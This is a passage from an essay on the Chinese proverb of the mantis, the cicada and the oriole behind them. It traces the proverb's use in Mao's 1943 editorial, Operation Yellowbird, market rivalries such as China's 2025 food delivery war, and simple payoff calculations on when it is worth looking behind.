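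The anecdotes also record little about advice that failed. In Liu's chapter, the First Emperor of Qin kills twenty-seven people for objecting to his treatment of his mother before Mao Jiao persuades him. The chapter preserves Mao Jiao's speech and none of the others, so we can't tell whether he argued better or just came at a better time. Indirect advice could fail too. The same chapter includes a letter from Mei Sheng to a later king of Wu, Liu Pi, who rebelled against the Han dynasty in 154 BCE. Mei Sheng compares the king's position to a huge weight hanging from a single thread and to a pile of eggs. Liu Pi ignored him and died in the revolt.

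When a ruler listens, the anecdote can't show whether the warning was right. The king of Wu disbands his army, so nobody learns whether an enemy would have attacked. Fuchai ignores the warning and so tests it, but Zhao Ye wrote the prince's speech more than five hundred years after Wu fell, when the outcome was already known.

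## Modern use: rivals, third parties and when to look behind

### Mao's two parables

Mao Zedong used the saying during a war whose outcome he did not yet know, unlike the tellers of the court stories. In *Some Pointed Questions for the Kuomintang*, an editorial of 12 July for a Communist newspaper, Mao (1943) warned China's ruling party not to attack the Communists while the Japanese army threatened it from behind.

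The Kuomintang, or Nationalist Party, governed the unoccupied part of China under Chiang Kai-shek. It was formally allied with the Communists against Japan, but each party wanted to lead the country. The historian Deng Ye describes two slogans that came out of a dispute over Chiang's 1943 book *China's Destiny*. One side said there would be no China without the Kuomintang, and the other said the same of the Communist Party.

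The Communists had their headquarters in the Shensi-Kansu-Ningsia Border Region, in the northwest. According to Mao, the Kuomintang kept three group armies nearby, two encircling the Border Region and the third guarding the Yellow River against the Japanese. This arrangement lasted for more than four years, until early July, when two of the three corps on the river left their posts and prepared to attack the Communists.

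Mao asked what the Kuomintang would do if the Japanese advanced close behind its troops, and imagined the Japanese watching through field glasses as the soldiers marched away. He then quoted the saying about the mantis and another about a snipe and a clam, and added that "there is truth in these two parables". In the mantis saying, the Kuomintang is the mantis, the Communists are the cicada and Japan is the oriole. Japan was almost literally behind the Kuomintang troops, who had turned their backs on the river.

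The snipe and the clam come from Su Dai's fable in the *Zhanguoce*, in which neither will let go and a fisherman takes both. The two sayings describe different kinds of trouble, though Mao used them as if they made the same point. The snipe and the clam are evenly matched, and the snipe can't save itself by deciding to stop because the clam has hold of its beak, so they need a truce. The mantis is stronger than the cicada and is about to win. It is in danger because it is hunting, and it can stop at any time without a truce.

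The two fables also differ in what the weaker side can expect. The fisherman takes both the clam and the snipe, whereas the cicada may fly off while the oriole eats the mantis. A Japanese attack would ruin the Communists along with the Kuomintang if the Communists were the clam, but might save them if they were the cicada.

Mao demanded that Chiang send the troops back to the river, which the Kuomintang, like the mantis, could do alone. He also proposed that the two parties join forces to drive out the Japanese, which, like a truce between the snipe and the clam, needed both sides. Like Wu Zixu, who wanted Fuchai to deal with Yue before Qi, Mao wanted the army to turn and face the enemy behind it rather than go home.

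Like Su Dai, he spoke for the side that was about to be attacked. That is a reason to check his account of the troop movements, but the danger could still have been real.

Mao's warning applied only if the Kuomintang had no secret understanding with Japan, and later in the editorial he wrote that he strongly suspected it had one. A mantis in league with the oriole has much less to fear from behind. The editorial is therefore partly a warning and partly an accusation. The warning assumes that the Kuomintang is careless, which doesn't fit well with accusing it of knowing what it is doing.

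A third possibility is that Chiang did look behind him and judged that the Japanese threat would soon turn elsewhere. Mao thought Chiang had acted because he believed Japan would soon invade the Soviet Union. People often quote Chiang as calling the Japanese a disease of the skin and the Communists a disease of the heart. Wu Zixu had used nearly the same comparison to argue for dealing with the enemy behind first, while Chiang used it to argue for dealing first with the one in front. The parable can't settle that disagreement, because it takes for granted that everyone can tell which enemy is the oriole.

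The Kuomintang did not go through with a full attack on the Border Region in 1943. In April 1944 Japan crossed the Yellow River in its Ichi-Go offensive, well to the east of the stretch Mao described, so the danger from Japan was real even if he was wrong about the place. By the time Japan surrendered in 1945, the long war had badly weakened the Kuomintang. The Communists, who were the cicada in Mao's version, gained from that fight as the fisherman does, and they won the civil war in 1949.

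### Taking the bird's side

Many speakers use the saying to recommend caution. In 2022, a 19-year-old student who grew up mostly in China called it one of her favourite proverbs and took it to mean that you need to be cautious, according to *The Mantis, The Cicada, and The Oriole*, an entry in USC's folklore archive. In an office example from *螳螂捕蝉，黄雀在后*, an entry in the online learners' dictionary p8nda, a man is so busy scheming against a coworker that he doesn't expect his boss to lay him off. The boss isn't obviously profiting from their rivalry, so even in a story about rivals, the danger can come from someone with no stake in the contest.

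Other people have put themselves in the oriole's place. After the Chinese government crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in June 1989, a Hong Kong network began smuggling wanted dissidents out of the country in what became known as Operation Yellowbird. It was a private effort by Hong Kong citizens, with help from the film industry and organised crime, according to the BBC's *The escaped dissident still pursued decades on by China*, though some people assumed that British or American intelligence had thought of it. Seven of the 21 most wanted students escaped soon after the crackdown, most of them with the operation's help, according to the 8964 Museum, an online museum about the events of 1989.

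The museum gives two explanations of the name. John Sham, a celebrity who helped plan the operation, connected it with the saying about the mantis. The police were the mantis, the dissidents they were searching for were the cicada, and the rescuers were the yellow bird behind them. Szeto Wah wrote in his autobiography that the name came from a poem by the early 3rd-century poet Cao Zhi, in which a youth frees a siskin from a net. The bird is then the prisoner rather than the rescuer. Szeto's account deserves more weight because he started the operation, although he gave it years later.

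Sham's version changes the saying considerably. The ancient bird wants only to eat the mantis, but Sham's bird is there to save the cicada. His version also leaves out whatever is behind the bird. The South China Morning Post's *Yellow Birders take flight*, a report from shortly before Britain returned Hong Kong to China on 1 July 1997, also derives the name from the saying. By then the rescuers were worried about their own safety. One admitted that their work plainly broke the law in both Hong Kong and China, and a handful planned to go into exile like the roughly 120 students and scholars they had helped.

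Some uses of the bird are less heroic. On 4 November 2026 an anonymous investor posted the proverb, *螳螂捕蝉，黄雀在后*, as a punning share tip on a forum for shareholders of Gold Mantis, a Chinese company. The investor said that if the bird beats the mantis, readers should buy a "bird" stock, and that the cheapest was Baoxiniao, whose name means roughly "bird of good news". The investor predicted that it was about to shoot up. The username was "Guangdong Leek School", and "leeks" is Chinese slang for small investors, whom bigger players harvest again and again. The post is only a joke, but it shows how easily people can use a proverb that warns the mantis to recommend the bird.

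Business writers give similar advice without using the saying. The "Thirty-Six Stratagems" is a traditional Chinese list of military tricks, and the ninth is to watch the fires burning across the river. ReadinGraphics' *Outwit your Competition with these 36 Business Stratagems*, a summary of a business book, applies it to small companies, advising them to stay out of fights between market leaders, wait until the leaders are exhausted and then "pick up the pieces".

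This advice can work, but the court stories are poor support for it. In the *Shuoyuan*, the bird is also a target, for someone with a pellet, and Liu blames all three animals equally. Someone who waits to strike last also has to know that nobody else is waiting. Zhuang Zhou, with his crossbow, was further back than any of the animals, and he too was wrong to think nobody was behind him. The advice also can't work for everyone in a market, because no company gets exhausted if they all wait for the others to exhaust themselves.

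### A third company joins the fight

China's food delivery war of 2025 is a good test of the idea of a profiting third party, although the reports about it don't use the saying. NLI Research Institute (2025), a Japanese research firm, put the 2024 market shares at 64% for Meituan and 33% for Ele.me, which belongs to the e-commerce group Alibaba. In February 2025 JD, another e-commerce company, announced its entry into the market. It offered customers coupons, waived restaurants' annual fees until May and promised social insurance to the couriers it employed. In April it published an open letter accusing a competitor, plainly Meituan, of forcing couriers to choose between the two companies.

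According to Sinica Podcast's *Tripartite rivalry*, Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao started a rapid delivery service in late April, while Meituan and JD were fighting each other. On 5 July Meituan handed out so many coupons that the rush of orders briefly crashed its app.

GMT Eight's *Food Delivery War One Year On* (2026) gives the market shares for the third quarter of 2025 as 46.9% for Meituan, 42.8% for Alibaba's services and about 10% for JD. The two sets of figures may not measure exactly the same market, but Meituan clearly lost share (about 17 percentage points) and Alibaba clearly gained it (about 10), so on market share alone Alibaba looks like the oriole.

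The comparison fails in two ways. Meituan could hardly have overlooked Alibaba, which already had a third of the market before JD arrived, and joining the fight was expensive. The three companies spent more than 80 billion Hong Kong dollars (about 10 billion US dollars) on subsidies, and Meituan had an operating loss of 14.1 billion yuan in one quarter. Yu (2025), in *Alibaba risks deepening $100 billion rout as turf war heats up*, reported in July that the battle had already wiped out $100 billion in market value. Alibaba, the oriole in this comparison, did not wait until its rivals were exhausted, so it had to fight as well. Customers, who had no part in the rivalry, did better, at least for a while, because the companies flooded them with vouchers.

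### When a look is worth the trouble

The saying is a warning to look behind, but it gives no idea how much effort to spend on looking. A small calculation with invented numbers helps. Only the relative sizes of the numbers matter.

Suppose a meal is worth 1 to the mantis, death is worth −50, and a bird is behind the mantis with probability *p*. If the mantis attacks without looking, it eats when there is no bird and dies when there is one, so its average payoff is (1 − *p*) − 50*p*, or 1 − 51*p*. Looking first always reveals any bird but lowers the payoff by 0.1, perhaps because it takes time. The mantis then eats if there is no bird and stays hidden if there is one, so its average payoff is (1 − *p*) − 0.1, or 0.9 − *p*.

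Looking is better than attacking blind when 0.9 − *p* > 1 − 51*p*. This simplifies to 50*p* > 0.1, so the mantis should look if the chance of a bird is more than one in 500.

| Chance of a bird | Attack blind | Look first | Stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.949 | 0.899 | 0 |
| 0.2% | 0.898 | 0.898 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 10% | −4.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 95% | −47.45 | −0.05 | 0 |

The threshold is the loss from looking divided by the loss from dying. The value of the meal doesn't affect it, because with or without a look the mantis eats only if there is no bird. A fatter cicada, or a richer kingdom, is therefore no reason to skip the look, unless the delay might let the prize escape. The severity of failure matters much more. If the worst outcome is a loss of 5 instead of 50, as it might be for a company that can survive a bad year, the threshold rises to 2%. If the chance of a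 bird is above 90%, the mantis shouldn't bother to look, since it would almost certainly have to stay hidden anyway.

The assumption that a look always reveals the bird is optimistic. Fuchai could look at Goujian as often as he liked and still see a loyal servant. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a bird and a look sometimes misses it. Looking, then attacking if no bird is visible, is better than staying hidden only if the look reveals more than 84% of birds. If the look is less reliable than that, the mantis should leave the cicada alone even when it sees no bird.

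### One more link in the chain

That calculation assumes that the bird attacks if it is there. But the bird may have something behind it too, and a clever bird will take that into account. Suppose instead that every hunter in the chain knows about all the others, values its life above a meal and is in danger only if it hunts. Each can then work out what to do by reasoning back from the last hunter.

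In the chain of cicada, mantis, bird and boy, if nothing threatens the boy, he will shoot the bird when it goes for the mantis. The bird knows this and holds back, so the mantis can safely eat the cicada. If there is also a pit that the boy will fall into if he takes aim, as in the *Hanshi waizhuan*, he holds back. The bird can then hunt safely, so the mantis must leave the cicada alone.

| Creature | Nothing threatens the boy | A pit threatens the boy |
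|---|---|---|
| Boy | Ready to shoot | Holds back |
| Bird | Holds back | Ready to hunt |
| Mantis | Eats the cicada | Holds back |

A hunter can go ahead if the number of dangers behind it is even, counting zero as even, and should hold back if the number is odd. The mantis has two dangers behind it in the first case and three in the second. Adding a danger to the end of the chain reverses the right choice for every hunter in front of it, so a mantis that has spotted the bird and the boy but missed the pit will attack when it should hold back.

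This result is fragile because the mantis would have to be about 98% sure that the bird had noticed the boy and would act sensibly. In the old stories, the bird doesn't know about the boy and would attack anyway. With the earlier numbers, the mantis's average gain from attacking is 1 − 51*p*, which is positive only if *p*, the chance that the bird attacks, is below about 2%.

Governments and armies seldom offer that much certainty. When Japan attacked in China in 1944, the United States was already advancing across the Pacific behind it. A bird following the rules above would have held back, but Japan attacked partly because the Americans were using air bases in China. The rule that only hunters are in danger also often fails. By Mao's account, Japanese forces had been shelling the Communists' river defences for six years, although the Communists were the cicada in his parable.

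The example is still useful as a warning against simple rules. Refusing to attack whenever someone is behind you is too cautious if they have good reason to stay put. It is also reckless to rely on your enemy's enemy to restrain him when another danger may be keeping that third party from acting.

### Guarding against everything

If there may always be another link, a careful person could keep looking forever. A king who did this would have his whole army guarding borders, and a mantis would go hungry. The first calculation doesn't solve this problem. Suppose there are twenty separate dangers, each with a 1% chance of being present, and checking for each one uses up 0.1 of a meal. Each check seems worthwhile on its own, since 1% is well above the threshold, but checking for all twenty can use up about two meals. Attacking without checking is even worse, because the chance that at least one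 danger is present is about 18%, so the mantis should give up on the cicada.

That answer is sensible once, but not if every tree carries the same risk. The calculation gives staying hidden a value of zero, but an animal that never eats will starve. A state that never acts may also grow weaker while its enemies grow stronger. The stories leave out these dangers of caution because their tellers wanted to stop a war.

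The twenty dangers are paralysing only if each needs a separate precaution. Mao's editorial contains a good illustration, although he was making a different point. People bolt their doors at night, he wrote, and everyone knows that this is "not fussiness but a precaution against burglars". One cheap bolt protects against all burglars, so the household can sleep without investigating each one. In the same way, one glance around the tree may reveal a magpie, an oriole or a boy, and a garrison on the river can stop an attack without knowing when it will come.

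For the remaining dangers, it matters whether a mistake can be undone. Inquirer Business' *Strategic timing*, a newspaper column about when companies should wait, argues that acting early is justified when waiting costs more than acting, "provided the bet remains reversible". A delivery company can stop handing out coupons after a bad quarter, so it can risk trying them before it has checked every rival. The mantis can't take back its attack once the bird has caught it, and an army far from home may not return in time to save the capital.
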